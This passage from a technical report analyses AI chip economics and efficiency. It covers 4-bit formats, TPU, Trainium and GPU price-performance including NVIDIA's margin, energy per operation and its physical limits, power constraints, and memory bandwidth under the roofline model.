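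The case for 4 bits is stronger for running a trained model than for training one. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA converted a trained model to NVFP4 and measured 2.43 times the throughput of BF16 on one interactive workload. Across 36 benchmarks, the median score was 99.62% of the BF16 score. Scores on a few tasks could have fallen much more than the median, and NVIDIA sells the chips that benefit from the format. But a buyer can repeat this test much more easily than a training run.

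### How much the formats contributed

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, needed to project GPU costs for a study of data storage. Using Epoch AI's hardware data, they found that the price of FP16 throughput fell by about 30% a year, while the price at each chip's lowest supported precision fell by about 41% a year. In terms of throughput per dollar, these are

1 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.43x a year and 1 / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.69x a year.

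The ratio between them is 1.69 / 1.43 ≈ 1.18, so shorter formats added about 18% a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a third of the total (ln 1.18 / ln 1.69 ≈ 0.32). This share is less than Dally's 40% mainly because the comparison starts at FP16 and leaves out the step from 32 bits to 16.

The first and last chips alone give almost the same rates. The P100 of 2016 cost $5,700 for 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, or $300 per trillion. Zheng and colleagues price the B200 of 2024 at $40,000 for 2,250 trillion, or about $18 per trillion. The price per trillion therefore fell 30% a year over the eight years. The B200 is four times as fast in FP4, so by that measure the price fell 41% a year, to about $4.40 per trillion. The 19% a year is therefore this fourfold gain spread over eight years (4^(1/8) ≈ 1.19), and buyers get it only if FP4 is good enough for their work.

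The FP16 trend also includes the one-time jump to tensor cores. According to Zheng and colleagues, the V100, which introduced them, cost $92 per trillion operations, less than a third of the P100's price a year earlier. From the V100 to the B200, FP16 throughput per dollar grew only about 1.26x a year. Two chips are weak evidence, but they suggest that progress without new formats or new kinds of compute units could be well below 1.43x a year.

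### Whether the gains are used up

Epoch AI argues that most of the easy gains from lower precision are gone and that formats have "little or no room to shrink further." Del Sozzo and colleagues made the same point against Huang's law in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* The arithmetic supports them, since going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. Even if each doubled performance as usual, together they would multiply it by 4.

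Using fewer than 4 bits has so far saved memory more than it has sped up arithmetic. Microsoft researchers trained BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a 2-billion-parameter model in which nearly all the weights are −1, 0 or 1. The weights still multiply 8-bit numbers, and on a GPU the software first unpacks the weights to 8 bits too.

NVIDIA built a similar idea into the tensor cores of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), a new mode stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values. Each block of 512 weights has its own table, so each weight takes 3 + 64/512 = 3.125 bits, 31% less than in NVFP4. The eight values can be placed where the weights cluster, while FP4's values have fixed spacing. But each table covers 512 weights, while NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16, so the new mode isn't necessarily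 more accurate.

The Rubin tensor core looks up each weight and then multiplies in FP8. A buyer who uses this mode stores and moves fewer bits but gives up the faster FP4 arithmetic. Rubin has twice Blackwell's throughput in both FP8 and FP4. Ibarra and colleagues attribute this mainly to tensor cores that process twice as many numbers per instruction, and none of the gain comes from shorter formats.

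Epoch AI's claim is therefore about right for peak arithmetic speed but too strong for storage, where Rubin already goes below 4 bits. Training could also use the existing formats more fully. Most 4-bit training runs still keep some layers in 16 bits, and Dory's 20% speedup is far below what the hardware allows. Fuller use would increase training per dollar without changing the peak figures behind most price-performance trends.

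## Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium compared with GPUs

In 2015, Google installed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip with dedicated hardware for multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA introduced tensor cores two years later. Amazon also went on to develop its own AI chips, including Trainium. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. The difference may come from a better design or from Google not paying NVIDIA's profit margin.

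### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of cells that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running sum and pass data to neighboring cells. Suppose a 2×2 array multiplies inputs with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) by weights with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Each cell holds one weight. The inputs move right and the sums move down. The top row of cells receives 5 and then 7. The bottom row receives 6 and then 8, starting one clock tick after the top row, so that each product is added to the right sum.

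| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | – |
| 3 | – | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The bottom cells output the finished matrix, with rows (23, 34) and (31, 46). The eight multiplications take 16 inputs, but the array reads only eight numbers from memory because each is used twice. It also never writes the intermediate sums back to memory. An ordinary arithmetic unit fetches its numbers from registers (small memories next to the unit), writes each sum back to them and needs an instruction for every step.

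A larger array saves more memory reads because it uses each input more times. The first TPU had 256 by 256 cells, so it read each input once and used it 256 times. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) explains that Google chose this design because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than arithmetic. A single 12-byte instruction could process a batch of 200 inputs, which takes about 13 million multiply-and-add steps (200 × 65,536).

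A large array wastes capacity when a matrix doesn't fit it. One of Google's networks used 600×600 matrices. The 256-wide array processed each matrix in nine pieces, which took 18 microseconds. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a 512-wide array would need only four pieces but 32 microseconds, because each piece would take four times as long and much of the array would be empty.

NVIDIA's tensor cores achieve much of the same saving with smaller blocks. Dally estimates that overhead accounts for 30 of the 140 picojoules a tensor core instruction uses, so removing it completely would save about 21% of the energy. This estimate leaves out data movement, where a large systolic array can still save more energy because it reuses each number more times.

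### The first TPU and its 2015 rivals

Google started the TPU project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centers. It aimed for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs at inference and had the chip running in its data centers 15 months later. Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell processor and NVIDIA's K80, a card with two GPU dies.

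| Per die | Haswell | K80 | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Peak used in the comparison (trillion operations per second) | 1.3, floating-point | 2.8, floating-point | 92, 8-bit integer |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Rated power (watts) | 145 | 150 | 75 |

The test used six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference demand. On average, the TPU was 15.3 times as fast as a K80 die when each network was weighted by how much Google used it, and 13.2 times as fast by the unweighted geometric mean. Individual results ranged from no speed advantage on one language network to 60 times the K80 die's speed on a simpler network.

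Response time explains part of the gap. Google's developers wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds, which ruled out large batches. On one network, the K80 could reach only 37% of its maximum throughput under that limit, while the TPU could reach 80%. But the TPU averaged only 23% of its peak across the six networks, mostly because its memory supplied data too slowly.

TPU servers delivered 14 to 16 times the performance per watt of K80 servers, or 25 to 29 times excluding the host processors' power. Google would not publish what it paid for its chips and used performance per watt as a stand-in for cost, so the results are only indirect evidence about performance per dollar.

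The choice of baseline matters even more. The TPU's peak was 33 times the K80's, but the K80's figure was for 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's later P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's peak. The P40's rated power was 250 watts, so the TPU still had 6.5 times the peak performance per watt, even though it was made on an older process node.

Jouppi and colleagues left out the P40 because Google could not have bought it in early 2015. They also turned off the K80's faster clock mode, but on the one network they tested, turning it on improved performance per watt by only 10%. The CPU comparison is weaker because 8-bit arithmetic made the Haswell about 3.5 times as fast on one network. A similar speedup on all six would have cut the TPU's advantage in performance per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. The study shows that the TPU was a good choice for Google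 in 2015, but much of its advantage came from using 8-bit numbers, which GPUs soon supported too.

### TPU and Trainium chips in 2026

Google now designs separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i), which it announced in April 2026. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed both as "coming soon", while the previous generation, Ironwood, was generally available.

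| Chip | Date | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | Released November 2025 | 4,610 (FP8) | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| TPU 8t | Announced April 2026 | 12,600 (FP4) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s |
| TPU 8i | Announced April 2026 | 10,100 (FP4) | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s |
| Trainium3 | Shipping since December 2025 | about 2,500 (FP4) | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s |
| Trainium4 | Planned for late 2027 | about 25,000 (FP4) | 288 GB | 24.5 TB/s |

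The eighth-generation figures are from Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*. Ironwood's peak is Google's total for a group of 9,216 chips, divided by 9,216. Its memory figures follow from a comparison with the TPU 8t in Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The Trainium figures are less certain because they are based on HeadTopics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips*, a news aggregator's article that assumes Amazon's claimed multiples apply to each chip.

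Google claims that the TPU 8t offers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar in large-scale training. That is also the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds (12,600/4,610), though the TPU 8t's peak is in FP4 and Ironwood's is in FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the matrix unit's throughput, so the TPU 8t's FP8 peak should be about 6,300 trillion operations per second, only 1.4 times Ironwood's. If the claim rests on peak speeds, most of the gain comes from using half as many bits per number. ServeTheHome notes that some of a chip's functions can't use FP4.

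Amazon's performance and efficiency targets for Trainium4 probably describe different workloads or different units of hardware. In December 2026 it promised ten times Trainium3's FP4 performance, up from an earlier target of six times, and twice its power efficiency. If both multiples applied to the same work on a single chip, Trainium4 would use five times as much power as Trainium3.

### How much of the price gap is NVIDIA's margin

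Epoch AI's sales analysis scores chips on performance per dollar, with an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 scoring 1. The scores use selling prices for NVIDIA's chips but procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's.

To put the chips on a similar basis, assume that NVIDIA's gross margin on each one is 73%, close to what the company has reported for its business as a whole in recent years. Production then costs 27% of the price, and the GB300's late-2025 score of 2.33 becomes

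2.33 / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 8.6.

| Chip | Epoch AI's score | Score without NVIDIA's margin |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 6.5 |
| GB300, using its FP4 peak | 2.33 | 8.6 |
| GB300, using its FP16 peak | 1.55 | 5.7 |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | 5.88 |

Without NVIDIA's margin, the GB300 offers about 1.5 times the TPU v6e's performance per dollar and twice Trainium2's. It would still lead if the margin were 70% (a score of 7.8) or 75% (9.3), and the TPU v6e would come out ahead only if the margin were below 60%. If the GB300 is measured by its FP16 peak, it and the TPU v6e are about equal.

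The calculation has several weaknesses:

- NVIDIA's company-wide margin also covers networking equipment and other products, so the GB300's own margin could be different.
- Google's costs still include its manufacturing partner's profit. If that were a third of what Google pays, removing it would raise the TPU v6e's score to 8.8, about the same as the GB300's.
- Neither side's costs include chip design. NVIDIA can spread its design costs over many more chips.
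- Production costs are uncertain. A 73% margin implies that an H100 costs about $7,000 to make, roughly twice the Raymond James estimate of $3,320.

Margin therefore explains essentially all of the TPU v6e's advantage over Blackwell. Its advantage over the H100 is a factor of 5.88, which is roughly 3.7 from margin multiplied by 1.6 from everything else, so margin accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Some of the remaining factor of 1.6 reflects the TPU v6e being about two years newer. Google still gets more computation for its money, whether or not its design is better.

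Other buyers benefit only if Google passes on some of the savings. Epoch AI's figures imply that a TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100. Google could charge outside customers up to about $10,400, a gross margin of 60%, and still match the GB300's peak performance per dollar. At NVIDIA's 73% margin, the TPU v6e's peak performance per dollar would be only 1.6.

A market price could soon replace this estimate, because Google and its chip partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's data do not include those sales yet. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon also sells its own chips.

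Rental prices are another kind of market price, but they also include power, buildings and the cloud provider's profit. Renters' claims about their savings are hard to use. Google Cloud reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities ran workloads two to four times as fast at 30% lower cost. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*, the head of the AI company Odyssey claimed 3.5 times the performance per dollar on Trainium3. The cloud companies chose both examples, and neither account specifies the hardware used for comparison.

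### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Some companies have moved further from the GPU's design by replacing high-bandwidth memory with SRAM on the processor. The Cerebras CS-3, a single processor made from an entire silicon wafer, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with over 6,000 times the bandwidth of the H100's memory. A Groq chip has only 0.23 gigabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of chips.

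*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested these chips and several others against GPUs. With small batches of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, Cerebras took 23% as long as an H100 to produce each token. Groq took 30% as long, and SambaNova's SN-40, which uses conventional memory for the model, took 49%. The Groq and SambaNova results came from the companies' online services, so Golden and colleagues could not inspect the hardware.

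Which chip has the advantage depends on batch size. In the study's calculations for a 70-billion-parameter model, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches. For larger batches, H100s, TPUs, SambaNova's chips and AMD's MI300 became competitive. Groq did well only when the calculations left out the time its many chips spend communicating. The study did not compare prices, so it can't show which chip offers the most performance per dollar.

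Golden and colleagues also report that idle GPUs used 20% of their rated power, compared with 30% for Intel's Gaudi accelerator, 40% for SambaNova and 80% for Cerebras. If each machine ran at full power half the time and sat idle the rest, the GPU would use 20% more energy per unit of work than if it were always busy, and the Cerebras machine would use 80% more.

The measurements are not fully comparable. Golden and colleagues took GPU power from the chips' monitoring software, but they measured Cerebras and SambaNova power at the supply to the rack, which can include cooling and other equipment. They also tested an older SambaNova model and the first generation of Gaudi. The Cerebras gap is probably too large to be only a measurement problem, but the smaller gaps are weak evidence about current products.

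Amazon now combines chips that use different kinds of memory. Its Trainium3SR, announced in December 2026, uses only SRAM and generates the answer after ordinary Trainium3 chips have processed the prompt. Amazon says this raises the output of its Ergo model from about 400 tokens per second to as many as 2,200, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*. Users would get answers faster, but the cost per token could still be higher.

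### Specialization and programmability

Specialized chips make the most sense for companies that run huge amounts of similar work, because they can leave out circuits they don't need and match the rest to their own models. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat explains that Google sized the TPU 8i's on-chip memory for the data that its reasoning models keep while generating an answer. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) conclude that specialized chips are better for stable, high-volume workloads and that GPUs remain the flexible default. They cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue.

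The main risk is that models change after the chip's design is finished. At a leading computer architecture conference in 2016, all nine papers on neural network accelerators covered convolutional networks, which are used mostly for images and made up only 5% of Google's inference work. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared a year later. TPUs adapted well because transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplications, but the first TPU's integer-only arithmetic was too limited. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) includes the lesson that some inference tasks need floating-point arithmetic.

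Software can be just as limiting. Golden and colleagues found that preparing a model to run on Groq's chips could take 75 minutes, and that getting a Llama model to work on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half. Among the alternatives to GPUs, Google's TPUs and Gaudi had the most mature software. GPU owners can also sell or rent their chips to almost anyone, because so much AI software runs on CUDA. Google keeps its TPUs, which has left little room for a second-hand market. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that even Amazon plans to install 2 million more NVIDIA GPUs over two years.

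Skeptics of specialization also argue that its gains come only once. Control circuitry took up only 2% of the first TPU's die, so later versions had almost none left to remove. If specialization kept producing extra gains, TPUs should have improved faster than GPUs. Peak 8-bit performance per chip rose 50-fold from the first TPU in 2015 to Ironwood in 2025, or 1.48x a year, and 96-fold from NVIDIA's P40 in 2016 to its B300 in 2025, or 1.66x a year. This comparison uses only two chips from each company and ignores price and power, but it gives no sign that TPUs have improved faster.

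Designers can still specialize further by making different chips for different stages of AI work, as Google and Amazon are doing. The gains in basic specifications are modest so far. The TPU 8t has 25% more peak arithmetic than the TPU 8i, which has 32% more memory bandwidth and three times the on-chip memory. Vahdat notes that both chips can run either kind of work.

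## Energy used per operation

A chip's energy efficiency is the number of operations it completes per joule. Because a watt is one joule per second, efficiency equals the chip's FLOP/s divided by its power in watts. At its dense FP16 peak and 700 watts, the H100 does about 1.4 trillion operations per joule, so each operation uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

### Koomey's law

In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Koomey, Berard and colleagues estimated how many computations a computer could do per kilowatt-hour at full load. They combined speed data, mostly from Nordhaus, with measurements of each machine's power use. Computations per kilowatt-hour grew about 55% a year from 1946 to 2009, doubling every 1.57 years, for a total gain of roughly a trillionfold. This trend is now known as Koomey's law.

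Computers' energy efficiency was improving before the microchip. It doubled every 1.35 years among the vacuum tube computers of 1946 to 1958, slightly faster than among personal computers after 1975 (1.52 years). Heat made tubes fail, so designers had a strong reason to cut power. Later, smaller transistors reduced cost and energy use together.

Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, reported that energy efficiency doubled every 1.6 years until about 2000, but then slowed to doubling every 2.6 years, or about 31% growth a year. He attributes the slowdown to the end of the voltage reductions in Dennard scaling. The 2011 study probably missed it because the last few years have little effect on a single trend line fitted to six decades of data, and only four of the years after 2000 had more than a few data points.

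Full-load efficiency is also a poor guide to the energy use of a computer that is mostly idle. Koomey and colleagues noted that typical business servers approached full load only 5% to 15% of the time. Koomey's later article *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reports that efficiency in idle and standby modes improved faster than efficiency at peak output. Idle efficiency matters less for AI chips, which cost so much that their owners try to keep them busy.

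### Performance per watt of AI chips

Recent growth rates for AI hardware cover almost the same range as Koomey's rates before and after 2000.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds, full load | 1946–2009 | 1.55x | 1.6 |
| The same, after the slowdown | from about 2000 | 1.31x | 2.6 |
| Leading GPUs and TPUs | to 2024 | 1.40x | 2.1 |
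| NVIDIA's top data-center GPU of each year, FP16 | 2007–2025 | 1.55x | 1.6 |
| Whole AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.34x | 2.4 |

The third row helps resolve a conflict in Epoch AI's overview, which says that energy efficiency grows 40% a year but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. The underlying analysis, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), gives a doubling time of two years, which is consistent with 40% annual growth. The 2.7-year figure may come from an older Epoch AI estimate for FP32 arithmetic on GPUs, which Ho and colleagues cite.

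However, the overview's example is closer to the slower rate. Epoch AI says that the B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released in 2020. In dense FP16, the A100 does 312 trillion operations per second at 400 watts and the B200 does 2,250 trillion at 1,000 watts, a gain of 2.9x in four years, or 1.30x a year. Comparing the B200's FP4 speed with the A100's FP16 speed would give a gain of nearly 12x.

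Del Sozzo and his colleagues found higher growth for NVIDIA's top GPUs, 55.4% a year, mainly because their series starts in 2007. Without the one-time jump from FP16 units and tensor cores, growth would be about 37% a year. The power rating of these chips rose 8.6% a year, from 171 watts for the C870 to 1,100 watts for the B300, so efficiency grew more slowly than speed. Memory bandwidth per watt grew only 19.4% a year.

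The supercomputer rate comes from Pilz and colleagues' 2025 study of AI supercomputers and covers a period that began after tensor cores arrived. These systems also use power for networking, cooling and ordinary processors. This overhead lowers their efficiency, but it slows efficiency growth only if its share of total power rises. Efficiency grew at a similar rate from the A100 to the B200, which suggests that the later starting date explains most of the gap.

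As with prices, the choice of operation affects the level of energy efficiency even more than its growth rate. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) lists the European supercomputer JUPITER at 63 billion operations per joule. That is less than a twentieth of the H100's figure, but JUPITER's is measured FP64 performance for a whole system, while the H100's is peak 16-bit performance for one chip.

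### Where the energy goes

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects energy costs for each part of an A100, mostly from another group's measurements. The table converts these costs to energy per 16-bit number.

| Action on an A100 | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with a tensor core operation |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation in a tensor core | 0.70 | 1x |
| One FP16 operation in a general unit | 13 | 19x |
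| Reading a number from the memory inside a processing cluster | 25 | 36x |
| Reading it from the cache shared by the whole chip | 75 | 108x |
| Reading it from HBM | 210 | 300x |
| Sending it over a link to another GPU | 128 | 183x |

The link appears to use less energy than HBM only because the HBM figure includes moving the data across the GPU, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The link figure, from a 2020 talk by Dally, covers only the transfer.

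Moving data takes so much energy because a chip has to charge a wire to send a bit, and a longer wire needs more charge. Ho and colleagues give a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter, a value that has barely changed as transistors have shrunk. At 0.7 volts, sending one bit a centimeter takes

½ × 2 pF × (0.7 V)² ≈ 0.5 picojoules.

Moving 16 bits from memory takes about 8 picojoules, or 11 times as much energy as a tensor core operation. Smaller transistors reduce the energy used for arithmetic, but the data must still travel a few centimeters from memory.

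The gap grew slightly in the next generation. For the H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per tensor core operation and 11.68 per bit read from HBM, based on measurements by the same group. Reading a 16-bit number then takes 187 picojoules, as much energy as about 360 operations. At these rates, the H100's tensor cores would draw 514 watts at their dense FP16 peak, and its memory would draw 313 watts at full bandwidth. Together they would draw 827 watts, before counting the rest of the chip, so a 700-watt H100 could not sustain both.

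A program can avoid most of the cost by using each number many times after fetching it. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, measured a B200 multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, in which every number takes part in 8,192 multiplications. Data movement took only 17.9% of the energy:

- 8.0% for reading the shared cache
- 3.8% for reading HBM
- 3.1% for transfers between the B200's two dies
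- 3.0% for receiving data at the processing clusters

When generating text for a single user, the chip reads every weight to produce each token and uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. Based on the H100 figures, reading a weight takes 187 picojoules and the arithmetic takes about 1. The server would have to process about 180 requests together for the arithmetic to use as much energy as reading the weights.

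Small batches waste some arithmetic too, because tensor cores work on blocks of a fixed size and fill any empty places with zeros. On an A100 running Llama 3.1 8B, Karfakis and colleagues found that this padding multiplied the number of matrix operations by up to 64 and accounted for up to 20.5% of the energy used above idle.

A chip's rated power is therefore a poor guide to the energy a job needs. In the same study's A100 runs, energy per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6 between jobs that took almost the same time. The energy figures are fairly reliable, since predictions based on them were off by an average of 3% to 7% across different kinds of A100 workloads.

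Saving energy can also make a chip faster. A talk by Froening (2026) gives the speed of a power-limited chip as

operations per second = power ÷ (energy per operation + energy to move its data).

A B200 doing large matrix multiplications reaches its 1,000-watt limit and slows its clock to stay within it. Liu and colleagues rewrote the matrix multiplication program to move less data. Compared with the best version in NVIDIA's library, their program took 0.6% more clock cycles but used 5.6% less energy, and it finished 5.2% faster because the chip could run at a higher clock speed.

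### The physical limit

The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for erasing information, known as the Landauer limit. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and an erased bit has none. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must absorb the difference as heat:

ΔS = k ln 2 − k ln 1 = k ln 2

Q ≥ TΔS = kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

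The energy an H100 uses for one FP16 operation is enough to erase about 250 million bits at the Landauer limit. Conventional chips can't get close to this limit because they need perhaps 10 to 100 times more energy per bit to store information reliably, they switch many transistors for each operation, and they have to charge the wires between them.

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such chips could become by adding the two main costs of a 4-bit operation:

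energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × wires × voltage²)

| Quantity | Estimated range at the limit | Midpoint (geometric) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
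| Capacitance of a wire | 20 to 200 pF per meter | 63 pF per meter |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

At the midpoints of their ranges, switching and wiring each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Their result is lower because in most draws one of the two energies is much larger than the other and largely determines the total.

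To compare this with the H100's FP16 efficiency, they divided by 16, the approximate ratio between the sizes of the two multipliers. The limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They treat this as the point that progress has a 50% chance of passing. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction. If efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate, the years until it reaches the limit are ln(remaining gain) / ln(annual factor), counted from the H100's release in 2022:

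| Remaining gain over the H100 | Years at 1.34x a year | Years at 1.55x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 41x (one standard deviation lower) | 13 | 8 |
| 207x | 18 | 12 |
| 1,040x (one standard deviation higher) | 24 | 16 |

The central estimate puts the limit at around 2040, or around 2034 if the 1.55x rate continues. The later date is more plausible because the 1.55x rate includes the one-time gain from tensor cores.

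The estimate applies only to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. It excludes optical links, computing inside memory and reversible logic, which would recover some of the switching energy. In a 1985 estimate cited by Koomey and colleagues, Richard Feynman put the theoretically possible gain in energy efficiency much higher, at 100-billion-fold. Computers had achieved only about a 40,000-fold gain by 2009.

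Two assumptions probably make the estimate too optimistic for conventional chips. First, the midpoint estimate assumes that the voltage falls from about 0.7 volts to around 0.24, even though leakage has kept designers from lowering it much for two decades. According to one paper that Ho and colleagues cite, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. Using 0.5 volts in the midpoint calculation raises the energy per operation 2.6-fold, which would reduce the 207-fold gain to about 80-fold. Second, the model counts only the short wires within the arithmetic units and leaves out moving data to and from memory.

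Dividing by 16 adds more uncertainty. In FP4, the limit is about 370 times the B300's peak efficiency, a larger gap than for the older H100. Real chips have not gained 16-fold in efficiency from using a quarter of the bits, so the remaining gain depends on the format a buyer uses.

Efficiency also limits how cheap computation can get. Even if an H100 were free, electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour would limit its owner to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar at 40% utilization. That is about 11 times what a dollar buys when the chip costs $30,000, so cheaper chips can't bring a larger gain unless efficiency improves or electricity gets cheaper.

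### Watts per dollar

Epoch AI observes that the power drawn per dollar spent on AI chips has stayed roughly flat, because efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate:

watts per dollar = (FLOP/s per dollar) ÷ (FLOP/s per watt)

The paper's growth rates only partly support the claim that watts per dollar stay almost constant. If performance per dollar grows 32% a year and energy efficiency grows 40%, watts per dollar fall about 6% a year. They stay almost constant only if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years. For NVIDIA's top GPUs, launch prices rose 22.7% a year and power ratings rose 8.6%, so watts per dollar fell about 11% a year before adjusting for inflation.

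The claim fits recent chips better. An H100 at $30,000 draws 23 watts per $1,000 of its price. A B300 draws 20 watts per $1,000 at the $55,000 price given by Del Sozzo and his colleagues, or 26 watts at $43,000, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for the GB300.

When watts per dollar stay flat, power demand grows as fast as spending on chips. At the H100's ratio, a billion dollars of chips draws about 23 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI warns that chips will sit in warehouses if the grid can't supply enough electricity.

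For a company already using all the power it can get, performance per watt matters more than performance per dollar. A site with 100 megawatts for its chips can run 250,000 A100s or 100,000 B200s, and the B200s would do 2.9 times as much FP16 arithmetic. Replacing the A100s could make sense even though they still work and are already paid for. With a fixed power supply, the site's computing capacity can grow only as fast as efficiency does, however much the company spends. NVIDIA now promotes its Vera Rubin systems partly on performance per megawatt.

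Delays in getting power can cost much more than the electricity itself. A 100-megawatt site could power about 143,000 H100s, which would cost $4.3 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes about $860 million, while a year of electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour costs about $88 million. A company facing such a delay could pay several times the usual price for power to avoid it and still save money.

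An owner with enough chips but too little power can also run each chip more slowly. On the B200, Liu and colleagues found that the voltage rises steeply near the top clock speed, and the energy of each operation grows with the square of the voltage, so the last gains in speed take the most energy. *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput* (Ding, Antepara and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest supercomputers as increasingly limited by power, and capping a chip's power as a well-known way to raise its efficiency. An owner who slows the chips needs more of them to do the same work, so this saves money only where power is harder to get than chips.

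## High-bandwidth memory and its lag behind arithmetic

A GPU's tensor cores can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory, and memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Whether this slows a program down depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory.

### The roofline model

The roofline model gives the highest speed a program can reach on a chip:

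attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat at the chip's peak, like the outline of a roof. The corner is at the balance point, the intensity equal to peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. Programs below that intensity are memory-bound, and programs above it are compute-bound.

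Multiplying two FP16 matrices with n rows and n columns takes 2n³ operations. The chip has to move at least three matrices of 2n² bytes each, so it performs at most 2n³/6n² = n/3 operations per byte. The H100's balance point is 295 operations per byte, so the matrices need at least 885 rows to keep its tensor cores busy. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers takes only about one operation per byte, which limits an H100 to at most 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak.

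The table calculates balance points from NVIDIA's specifications.

| Year | GPU | Dense FP16 peak (trillion per second) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Balance point (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 | 19 | 0.73 | 26 |
| 2017 | V100 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| 2020 | A100, 40 GB | 312 | 1.56 | 200 |
| 2022 | H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| 2024 | B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 4,000 | 22 | 182 |

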